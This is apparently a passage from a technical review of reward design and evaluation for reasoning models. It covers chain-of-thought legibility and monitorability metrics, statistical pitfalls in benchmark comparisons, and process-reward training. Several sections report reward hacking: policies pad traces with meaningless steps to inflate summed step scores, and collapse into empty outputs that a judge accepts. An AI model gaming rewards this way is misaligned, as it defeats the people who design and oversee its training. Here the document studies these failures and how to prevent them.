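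To validate the autorater, the researchers first wrote several versions of a solution to one chemistry problem, with increasingly flowery language or increasingly large gaps, and revised the prompt until the autorater's scores matched their own. They then used automated methods to damage a larger set of real traces. Encoding the text, translating it into a fictional language or replacing words with nonsense lowered legibility to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. Deleting paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage but often left legibility intact. These tests show that the autorater detects severe damage, but not that its scores match how well people understand ordinary traces.

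Real models score close to 100% of the maximum. The problems came from four difficult benchmarks, and the judges were two versions of Gemini 2.5.

| Model | Legibility (Pro judge) | Legibility (Flash judge) | Coverage (Pro judge) | Coverage (Flash judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
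| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 94.0 |

No trace scored below 2 for legibility. The judge took points off for repetitive or convoluted text and, in DeepSeek-R1's case, for occasional switches into Chinese. Both judges ranked the models in the same order for legibility, but changing the judge moved Qwen3's score by 3.7 points, more than the gap between the best and worst models under the Pro judge.

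Training does change the rubric scores. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for long responses. They took the geometric mean of the two rubric scores, √(legibility × coverage), so a trace with 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage gets 2.83 and the German derivation gets 0. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200, a total drop of about 8%, while the median trace shrank by two-thirds, from 681 tokens to 230. Some of the drop in score may reflect lower ability, because the average included all sampled traces and accuracy also fell, from 50% to 44%.

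### Whether a weaker model can use the trace

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, replace the judge's opinion with a task. They take a correct-answer trace from a strong model, cut it after every third sentence, and give each opening portion to a much weaker model as if the weaker model had written it. The weaker model continues for up to 1,024 tokens and answers. If the trace is legible in their sense, the weaker model should often succeed. They summarise the results in two numbers:

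first-order transfer utility = average accuracy of the weaker model over all positions in the trace

second-order transfer utility = −Σ h(x) log h(x) ÷ log(number of positions)

where h(x) is the share of traces on which the weaker model first succeeds at position x. If there are five positions and the weaker model fails at the first two and succeeds at the other three, first-order utility is 0.6. Second-order utility measures how evenly the useful information is spread. It is 1 if first successes are equally common at all five positions, 0 if they always come at the last, and 0.43 if half come at the first and half at the last.

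The study covered 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and law-school logic puzzles (LSAT). The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. In the table, 1 is the best rank. For length, redundancy and backtracking, the lowest value ranks best.

| Model | Accuracy | First-order | Second-order | Length | Redundancy | Backtracking |
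|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 11 | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
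| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

According to the paper's abstract, the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility. GPT-OSS-120B fits this pattern, but Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1, which tie for third in accuracy, rank first and third for first-order utility. Across all model-dataset combinations, the rank correlation between utility and accuracy is −0.39, a modest tendency with large exceptions.

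Length is a bigger concern because it correlates with first-order utility at +0.68. Roytburg and colleagues removed the part of the score that length predicts and compared the new ranking with the old. The two rankings correlated at 0.73 over all datasets together but only 0.41 on MATH and 0.44 on GPQA, so much of the original ranking within those two datasets may reflect how much text the models write.

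Another problem is that a trace may state its answer early, so the weaker model can simply copy it. When the team counted only the portions in which a detector had not yet found an answer, Kimi-K2 fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 11th to last on MATH and from ninth to last on GPQA, while OpenReasoning-32B came first on all three datasets. The detector also makes mistakes, with F1 scores (which reflect both missed answers and false alarms) between 0.70 and 0.82.

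As an external check, the team had weak models judge whether whole traces were correct, including some with planted errors. On MATH, Phi-3-Mini raised fewer false alarms on traces from models with higher first-order utility. The rank correlation between this utility and precision, the share of flagged traces that really were wrong, was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. On GPQA, no relationship remained after adjusting for length, and the judges were little better than chance. Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest judge, did worse overall on planted MATH errors when transfer utility was higher, but this reversal is hard to interpret because the judge was below chance on that task. The evidence that transfer utility predicts how easily a weak reader can check a trace is therefore good for mathematics with a competent small judge, but weak elsewhere.

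### Testing human readers

Human studies measure legibility more directly, but they cost more and differ in what they ask readers to do. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem was correct, and recorded their accuracy and time. By this definition, a solution is legible if people can verify it, regardless of how the model arrived at it. Contractors judged solutions reliably before the model was trained. After it was trained only to give correct answers, they became slower and less accurate, most of all on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve.

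Comprehension questions come closer to testing whether a reader can follow the reasoning. In the user study for *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that visualises traces, participants read a trace and answered nine questions. They had to summarise the model's strategy, find the step at which it became confident, estimate how much of the trace was checking, and point out redundant steps. A reader could do well on these questions and still miss an error such as a wrong sign. The interface also logged participants' time, and they rated their mental workload afterwards.

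The simplest approach is to ask for ratings. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, ran separate studies for four kinds of text: raw DeepSeek-R1 traces, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, and correct traces generated by an algorithm. Participants rated the algorithmic traces highest and the raw R1 traces lowest on every dimension. Yet R1 scored 99.2% for legibility with the Gemini 2.5 Pro autorater. Both results can be right, because the rubric gives full marks to anything a person could follow, even if following it is hard work. But a score of 99% clearly doesn't mean that readers find the text easy. (One of the dimensions was faithfulness, which participants had no way to observe, so those ratings can only reflect how faithful a trace looks.)

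### Length, repetition and language

Most easily computed proxies measure how much work a trace takes to read. The most common is token count, which averaged from 686 for Gemma-3-12B to 5,716 for OpenReasoning-32B in Roytburg and colleagues' data. Step count is similar but depends on how the researcher divides the trace, and a policy can lower it by putting two steps on one line.

A variant compares the length with a reference, which in the training by Anwar and colleagues is the median length of the sampled group. If four correct responses have 200, 300, 400 and 800 tokens, the median is 350. The shorter two get no penalty, the third gets (400 − 350) ÷ (800 − 350) = 0.11, and the longest gets 1. This penalty helps limit length, but it would be a poor measure of legibility because the reference changes with the policy. If every response gets shorter, the median falls too, and the penalty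 doesn't show that the traces have become too short to follow. A fixed reference, such as the length of a human solution, would avoid this problem, though a good trace may still need a different length.

Redundancy and backtracking are more informative about content. Roytburg and colleagues define redundancy as the share of sentences whose numerical representations nearly match that of an earlier sentence (a cosine similarity above 0.85). They set the threshold after comparing the rankings it produced with their own impressions of the traces. For backtracking, a language model counts the steps at which the trace abandons its approach. On 60 traces, its counts ranked the traces much as two human annotators did, with a correlation of 0.72, but rarely matched their exact counts. Sivakumaran and colleagues instead count words and phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on". None of these methods measures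 comprehension, and a reader may prefer a trace that corrects a mistake to one that hides it.

Two measures of language mixing are common: the share of words in the prompt's language, which DeepSeek used as a reward, and the legibility rubric. For an English prompt, an English trace with one German sentence in ten has a share of about 0.9, while fluent English nonsense has a share of 1. On the rubric, the mixed trace would score 2 or 3 and the nonsense at most 2. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that their language rule is too strict for tasks such as translation, where another language belongs in the reasoning.

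### Four hard cases

Trace B reaches 14 through two sign errors that cancel. It is easy to read, so it should get 4 for legibility, since the rubric by design doesn't penalize the errors. The length proxies can't distinguish it from A either. The errors may briefly affect transfer utility. If the weaker model does algebra reliably, it gets 14 when given B's first line or first two lines, −14 when the false third line is added, and 14 again when it can copy the answer from the last line. B therefore scores 0.75, while A scores 1. The effect is much larger when the final answer is also wrong. On MATH, Phi-3-Mini's average fell from 53% with correct-answer traces to 19% with wrong-answer ones. Of these measures, only timed checking targets the error itself, because a reader who accepts B has made a mistake.

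A terse correct solution, such as "The denominator is 35, so the numerator is 14", would get 4 for legibility and perhaps 2 for coverage, which seems right. It would look ideal on length, redundancy and backtracking. Its first-order utility may also be high, since the weaker model only has to copy the answer, and the version restricted to answer-free portions would have nothing to score. A person with 45 seconds could confirm that 3 × 14 − 7 = 35 and 14/35 = 2/5, and so judge the solution correctly without learning how to find 14.

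When a trace is padded with restatements, the rubrics do not penalise the length itself, although the judge sometimes takes points off if the repetition makes the argument hard to follow. The redundancy measure is designed to detect this padding. Padding can raise or lower transfer utility, because that measure averages over positions in the trace. For example, if the weaker model fails after steps one and two of a four-step trace and succeeds after steps three and four, the score is 0.5. Adding four restatements of the answer at the end raises the score to 6/8 = 0.75, while adding four restatements of the question at the start lowers it to 2/8 = 0.25. Training a policy on this measure would therefore reward it for reaching its answer early and then adding more text.

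A capable model used as a judge may not notice a missing step that would stop a human reader, because it can supply the step itself. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's ability affects which steps a trace can skip and still get full coverage. Agreement among judges doesn't rule out this problem. Anwar and colleagues rescored traces from before and after further training meant to restore monitorability, and found gains of 0.18 to 0.19 with three judges from different companies. All three are strong models and could overlook the same gaps.

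Transfer utility explicitly depends on the reader's ability, which affects absolute scores much more than comparisons between models. Replacing Phi-3-Mini with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 as the reader raised scores on a subset of MATH from a range of 0.49–0.75 to 0.62–0.85, but hardly changed the ranking of the 12 models (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92). A reader may still favour models from its own family. When Qwen2.5-14B was the reader, models built on Qwen gained an average of two places on MATH.

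### What reward comparisons report

Few comparisons of rewards measure legibility in any of these ways. Sivakumaran and colleagues do, using the legibility rubric with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Training Qwen3-14B on correctness alone lowered its average legibility score from 93.2% to 91.1%. The drop is probably real, because it appeared on all four benchmarks and the same judge scored every trace. But it is smaller than the 3.7-point difference that changing the judge made to Qwen3-235B's score. Anwar and colleagues use both rubrics, and Kirchner and colleagues use timed human checks.

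Studies of trace errors, such as Uesato and colleagues' and those that use CoT-Pass@K, measure whether the reasoning is valid, not whether a reader could follow it comfortably. A correct proof in the wrong language should still pass if the rater can read it.

PRM scores are no substitute for a legibility measure either. Roytburg and colleagues compared transfer utility with the scores of two general reward models and a mathematics PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose step scores they averaged over each trace. On the 1,761 problems that all 12 models solved, the correlations with first-order utility were −0.08 and −0.09 for the general reward models and −0.05 for the PRM. When they included all traces, the PRM's correlation stayed near zero, but the general models' correlations were around −0.3, which suggests that those models' scores reflected differences in accuracy. The PRM is trained to judge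 whether steps are right, so among traces that reach the correct answer, one would not expect it to give much higher scores to those that a weaker reader can use.

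## What a fair comparison of rewards must control

Suppose a hybrid scheme scores 23.3% on the 2024 AIME and GRPO with an outcome reward scores 20%. The hybrid reward may explain the difference, but so could luck, extra compute, extra information from the PRM, or a weak baseline. Many published gains are no larger than these 3.3 points.

### How much a 30-problem test can show

The AIME has 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points, and the difference above is a single problem. If a policy attempts each problem once and gets 20% right, the standard error of its score is

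√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 30) = 0.073

or 7.3 points. That is roughly how far the score would typically move if the test used 30 other problems of the same kind.

Averaging over many attempts removes only part of this error. Suppose the policy solves five of the 30 problems 80% of the time, five 40% of the time and the other twenty never, which gives 20% overall. Random variation between attempts contributes 4.7 points of error with one attempt per problem and 1.2 with sixteen. The choice of problems contributes 5.6 points however many attempts the policy makes. The combined error is 7.3 points with one attempt per problem and 5.7 with sixteen.

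Testing both policies on the same problems helps, because a hard set lowers both scores. But the measured gain still depends on which problems are in the set. If the hybrid scheme raises the success rate on three of 30 problems from 0% to 60% and changes nothing else, its average gain is 6 points with a standard error of 3.3, even with unlimited attempts at each problem.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-evaluated published models under one protocol. They recommend at least ten evaluation seeds (repeats with different random numbers) on small tests such as the 2024 AIME, where the standard deviation across ten seeds was mostly between 2 and 7 points. Moving one model to a different computing cluster changed its score by up to 8 points, and changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, changed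 scores by up to 15 points. Baseline scores copied from another paper are therefore unreliable for comparison.

Small tests also carry too much weight in averages. In a plain mean of five benchmarks, one AIME problem moves the result by 0.67 points and one MATH-500 problem by 0.04. When Ye and colleagues compared a process filter with GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter policy, the filter raised the five-benchmark mean from 49.9% to 51.7%, but the AIME score fell from 20.6% to 17.5%, a difference of less than one problem. The three larger benchmarks rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points, which is better evidence than either the AIME result or the mean.

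Relative percentages can make small changes look large. On a 30-problem test, solving one more problem adds 3.3 points, which is a relative gain of 50% from a baseline of two solved problems but only 7% from a baseline of 15. Agrawal and colleagues summarise their average gains as about 20% and 12% for two model sizes. From a baseline score of 30%, a 20% gain could mean a score of 36% if the gain is relative, or 50% if it is in percentage points.

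### Repeating the training

Sampling sixteen answers per problem gives a better estimate of one trained policy's performance, but it doesn't measure how much performance would vary if the training were repeated. Many studies report only one training run per scheme.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards, describes an extreme case in which a language-model judge supplied a right-or-wrong reward. Of 10 training runs on MATH, 5 collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted. A team that trained only once would have been equally likely to report a success or a failure.

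Ordinary runs presumably vary less, but even modest variation matters. If scores differ between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. With three runs per scheme, the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

### Matching the compute

A process filter samples traces that it then discards, and any scheme with a PRM has to run the PRM. Ye and colleagues estimate the total as

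cost = generation + 3 × training + PRM scoring

where the 3 reflects roughly how much more arithmetic it takes to train on a trace than to pass it through the model once. They compared GRPO with 16 traces per problem, all used for training, against a filter that samples 16 and trains on 8. Let one pass of the policy over one trace cost 1. GRPO then costs 16 + 3 × 16 = 64. With a PRM the same size as the policy, the filter costs 16 + 3 × 8 + 16 = 56.

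If the policy has 1.5 billion parameters and the PRM has 7 billion, each PRM pass takes about 4.7 units of compute, and the filter's total rises to 115, nearly twice that of GRPO. Ye and colleagues ran their matched-compute test on the 7-billion-parameter policy, where the filter still performed better, so the result may not hold for their smaller policy.

Drawing more samples can by itself produce much of a gain. Ye and colleagues also tested their filter with RAFT++, a method that trains only on correct traces. Without the filter, RAFT++ averaged 35.3% with four samples per problem and 37.8% with eight. Sampling eight and keeping the best four by process score gave 39.3%. The filter seems to add 4.0 points over the four-sample baseline, but it adds only 1.5 over the baseline that also draws eight.

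A fair comparison must also match test-time budgets. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that studies often give the trained model many attempts per problem and its baseline only a few. When they reran published models under matched conditions, several widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared.

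### What the PRM already knows

Agrawal and colleagues and Ye and colleagues train 1.5-billion-parameter policies with scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues built with the help of a 72-billion-parameter judge. The outcome-only baseline learns from an answer key, but the hybrid policy also receives information from two larger models, so its gain may come from distillation, which means using a larger model's outputs to train a smaller one.

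The gain is still useful to anyone who has the PRM. But it doesn't show that step scores are a better way to use the larger model than, say, training on its solutions, which can be very effective. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 7.3% on the 2025 AIME, and OpenThinker, a version trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, scored 26.0%. A fair test of a hybrid scheme against distillation would need a distillation run with the same teacher and compute, and hybrid studies rarely include one.

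Comparing two hybrid schemes that use the same PRM avoids most of the problem, since both policies get the same information. Another option is to use a PRM smaller than the policy. When Ye and colleagues scored their 7-billion-parameter policy with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, two versions of the filter averaged 50.5% and 51.0%, against 49.9% for GRPO. Those gains can't be due to a larger scorer, although the small PRM's training labels may still have added information. The gains are also small enough that repeated runs are needed to confirm them.

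### Whether the baseline is good enough

In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting models' scores reported in seven popular reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardised scores for the same models. Most of the papers had substantially underestimated the starting model. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when evaluated properly. The likely causes were unsuitable prompts, short token limits, poor temperature settings and programs that failed to extract the answer from the model's output.

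Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the last of these. Four pairs of released models, each before and after training on mathematics, answered multiple-choice questions from other fields. The average gain was 22.5 points when answers were extracted with programs from public code, but only 4.0 points with a program that recognised an answer anywhere in the text, boxed or not. Training had mostly taught the models to put their answers in a box. On free-form mathematics, the models already boxed their answers before training, and reading only the box had almost no effect on the measured gain. It also had almost no effect for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by a different recipe.

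Two policies trained from the same model will often both learn the format, in which case the error largely cancels out unless one scheme teaches the format sooner and the study stops early.

The outcome-only run also needs a good verifier. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, fixing a rule-based checker that had been rejecting correct answers raised the trained policy's score from 51.8% to 54.5%. This gain was larger than the filter's gain over GRPO, and it required no process reward. Rival hybrid schemes also need careful tuning. Ye and colleagues report tuning each method to its best setting, but they took the weight β for their weighted sum from an earlier paper.

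### Gains from uninformative rewards

Most hybrid studies train Qwen2.5 models and test them on standard mathematics benchmarks, where even a meaningless reward can produce a large gain. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and varied only the reward. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points. Rewarding only answers that matched an incorrect label raised it by 24.1 points, rewarding answers at random by 21.4, and rewarding any boxed answer by 13.8. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing or got worse with the last three rewards.

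Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping rule. If one update can raise a token's probability by at most 20%, a token at 0.10 can rise only to 0.12, while a token at 0.85 can't reach its limit of 1.02. Random rewards would then strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code that it can't run, and the share of its solutions containing code rose from 65% to over 90%.

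More code can't explain the whole 21.4-point rise in accuracy. Before training, solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%. At those rates, increasing the share of solutions with code from 65% to 90% would raise accuracy by only about 8 points.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data (contamination). They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

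| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, which is strong evidence that it had seen many of them. Wu and colleagues found similar results for the newer Qwen3 models. The gains in *Spurious Rewards* fit this pattern. On the 2024 AIME, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, but on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models' training data, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

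To test the rewards on new problems, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with five or ten steps. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random ones did not, and inverted ones quickly ruined performance. However, the problems differed from competition mathematics in more than being new. Their answers had many decimals, so the researchers had to replace the right-or-wrong reward with one for getting close.

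In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that what matters is whether the model is already good at the task. They included two kinds of logic puzzle, Operation and Cipher, and found no sign of contamination in either. Both models could often solve the Operation puzzles within several attempts, but not the Cipher puzzles.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | Qwen2.5-7B, Cipher | Llama-3.1-8B, Operation |
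|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8% | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.4% |
| Correct | 71.0% | 82.4% | 20.4% | 76.0% |
| Random | 57.5% | 53.6% | 3.6% | 69.2% |
| Incorrect labels | 57.0% | 60.8% | 3.2% | 70.0% |
| Format only | 55.3% | 37.2% | 4.4% | 68.8% |

The Operation results show that rewards can produce a gain without contamination. For Llama, random rewards did barely better than format rewards, so the model may mainly have learned how to present its answers. Format explains less of Qwen's gain. The correct reward did best in every column, by a wide margin for Qwen.

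Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, question the clipping explanation. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and random rewards often helped more without it. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also improved, which they take as evidence against contamination as the explanation. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama and the teacher model show contamination on MATH-500, so this result doesn't rule contamination out.

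Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. In a group of 16 traces with 12 right answers, correct rewards put each right answer 0.25 above the group average, for a total lead of 3. With coin-flip rewards, the expected lead is 0 for both strong and weak models. The calculation helps explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they should improve.

The cause remains unsettled, but the effect complicates hybrid studies. Adding process scores changes which traces the policy learns from and how strongly, and on these models such changes might raise a benchmark score even if the process scores contain no information. The best control is to keep the scheme and replace the process scores with random or shuffled ones. Ye and colleagues ran a version of this control for their filter, and choosing traces at random did only slightly better than GRPO. Testing on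 newer problems also helps. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained by a method called LIMR scored 10 points higher than its starting model on the 2024 AIME but 0.9 points lower on the 2025 one.

### A checklist for reading a comparison

- Convert the gain into points, and then into the number of problems it represents.
- Look for several training runs per scheme, as well as several answers per problem.
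- Count the traces sampled, the traces used for training and the PRM passes on each side.
- Compare the PRM, and the models that labelled its data, with the policy in size. Give more weight to comparisons where rival schemes share a PRM.
- Check the baseline against other evaluations of the same model, and make sure both sides had the same prompt, token limit, verifier and tuning effort.
- Look for a test newer than the model's training data and for a policy from another model family.
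- See whether random or shuffled process scores produce the same gain.

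## Adding a process score to the answer reward

The simplest hybrid scheme is the weighted sum. Studies use two versions:

R = o + β(s₁ + … + sₙ)

R = (1 − λ)o + λq

The process score q can be added to the answer reward o as o + βq or as (1 − λ)o + λq, where β or λ is the weight of the process score. Under GRPO, the second version is equivalent to the first with β = λ ÷ (1 − λ), because standardising the rewards cancels any common factor. So λ = 0.5 means β = 1, and λ = 0.9 means β = 9.

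If a scheme sums the step scores instead of averaging them, a policy can raise its reward just by writing more steps. Five steps that score 0.9 each have a sum of 4.5 and a mean of 0.9. Ten such steps have a sum of 9, but their mean is still 0.9.

### Why researchers expected it to work

The case for adding step scores to the reward came from using them to choose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and had a process reward model (PRM) pick one for each problem. Its pick was correct for 78.2% of the problems, a higher rate than an outcome reward model (ORM) or a majority vote achieved, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

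Those two reward models had different training data, so the team also ran a smaller controlled comparison. Their large PRM labelled one set of solutions in two ways: step by step up to the first mistake, or with a single label that was positive only if every step passed. A third set of labels came from checking the final answer. When the resulting reward models were used to choose among 500 solutions, the one trained on step labels did best at every dataset size, and the one trained on final-answer labels did worst. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels to the fact that they show where the mistake is. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake, so a label that only marks the solution as wrong adds little information.

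It seemed reasonable to expect the same information to help a policy. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced these results, describes the method as directly training a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse, but the experiments did not use reinforcement learning to train a policy.

The selection experiments also avoided the problem with sums, which reward a solution for adding steps. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which are probabilities, so an extra step could only lower a solution's score or leave it unchanged.

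### Padding in PPO training

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested the sum of process and answer rewards as a training reward. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, giving a weight of 1 to each step score and 5 to a correct answer. They trained the process reward model from the same model on hard Monte Carlo labels, with Qwen2-7B-Instruct generating eight completions per step.

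The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set. Greedy decoding always picks the policy's most likely next token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Answer + ORM score | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Answer + sum of PRM scores (after 1 epoch) | 11.16% | 14.68% |
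| Answer + standardised PRM scores (after 2 epochs) | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Answer + standardised PRM scores (after 5 epochs) | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Answer + PRM with Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Answer + PRM with Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Answer + PRM with Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The ORM made no difference, presumably because it only estimates what the answer check already measures exactly. Adding the sum of PRM scores to the reward cut the model's greedy accuracy to less than half its original level within one epoch, and performance got worse after that. Standardising the PRM scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the collapse, so the scheme still looked nearly harmless after two epochs.

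Gao and colleagues print a trace that shows what went wrong. The policy had to find the tenth term of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. Its first five steps score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, a total of 4.78. Even these steps, as printed, are little more than headings ("Establish formula", "Solve"). The policy then keeps adding steps such as "Step ready" and "Step nothing" until the return, the total reward for the trace, reaches 146.42.

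Even if the answer was right and earned the reward of 5, the filler contributed at least 136.64, as much as 27 correct answers. No step can score above 1, so the trace must contain at least 137 filler steps. The PRM rated this filler as poor, scoring the last three steps 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13, but the sum still rewards any step that scores above zero. At an average of 0.15, 34 filler steps add more reward than a correct answer.

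Reducing the weight of the step scores to a tenth would only raise that number to 334. Gao and colleagues also tried two standard remedies on a correct solution they had padded by hand with nonsense steps, a repeated middle step or a repeated last sentence. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step could still leave the padded version with a higher return than the original in all three cases. Averaging the scores over the steps failed when the last sentence was repeated often enough. If three steps score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95, their mean is 0.82, but writing the last one three more times raises it to 0.88.

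Padding can also hide errors when the reward uses the mean step score. One detected error lowers the mean by 0.2 in a five-step trace but by only 0.05 in a twenty-step trace. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a judge's average step score made up 40% of the reward and its overall verdict the other 60%. The training reward and the number of steps rose together, because the judge caught only a few of the mistakes in long solutions.

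Padding may not be the only cause of collapse. *PRPO* (2026) hypothesizes that process scores fluctuate from step to step and so give the policy conflicting advantages. Using only a trace's lowest score would avoid this but would discard the other scores.

### How Clip and Delta bound the total

Gao and colleagues' two repairs change the step scores before adding them up. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

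r′ₖ = min(rₖ − η, 0)

Steps can no longer add to the reward, so the process total is at most 0 and the largest possible return is 5, the reward for a correct answer.

Delta replaces each score with its difference from the next one. In a trace with K steps,

r′ₖ = rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1

r′ₖ = rₖ for k = K − 1

r′ₖ = 0 for k = K

In the sum of these process rewards, every score after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total is r₁, which is at most 1. The last step gets no process reward because the answer check already covers it.

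PPO credits each step with all the reward from that step to the end of the trace, so the repairs also change which steps training encourages. The table gives the total process reward from each step onwards, treating the eight printed steps of the padded trace as a complete trace and using η = 0.9.

| Step | PRM score | Plain sum | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand pattern | 0.98 | 5.23 | −2.25 | 0.98 | 0 |
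| 2. Find known numbers | 0.97 | 4.25 | −2.25 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 3. Establish formula | 0.96 | 3.28 | −2.25 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 4. Plug numbers in | 0.94 | 2.32 | −2.25 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 5. Solve | 0.93 | 1.38 | −2.25 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 6. (a symbol) | 0.20 | 0.45 | −2.25 | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| 7. "ready" | 0.12 | 0.25 | −1.55 | 0.12 | −0.78 |
| 8. "nothing" | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |

Under the plain sum, adding filler increases the credit for every earlier step. Clip penalises the filler, but it also penalises the first five steps for the filler that follows. Delta credits each step with its own score, regardless of later steps. Combining Clip and Delta leaves the first five steps neutral and penalises the filler, except for the final step.

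Neither repair makes the PRM better at detecting filler. Clip doesn't penalise a padded step that scores above η. It may also favour short traces, since it penalises a valid step that scores slightly below η but not a missing one.

Gao and colleagues then trained six models with the answer reward alone and with both repairs added. These are the results on MATH.

| Model (all Instruct versions) | Greedy: before | Answer only | + Clip and Delta | Sampled: before | Answer only | + Clip and Delta |
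|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 24.90% | 30.58% | 31.44% | 16.79% | 27.05% | 28.20% |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 69.98% | 70.26% | 70.94% | 64.51% | 66.29% | 68.13% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.00% | 76.34% | 76.78% | 72.05% | 74.22% | 74.63% |
| Qwen2-7B | 57.54% | 60.14% | 60.54% | 48.27% | 56.39% | 58.17% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 75.30% | 76.42% | 76.00% | 72.09% | 73.12% | 74.09% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.30% | 83.16% | 83.38% | 52.76% | 79.95% | 81.22% |

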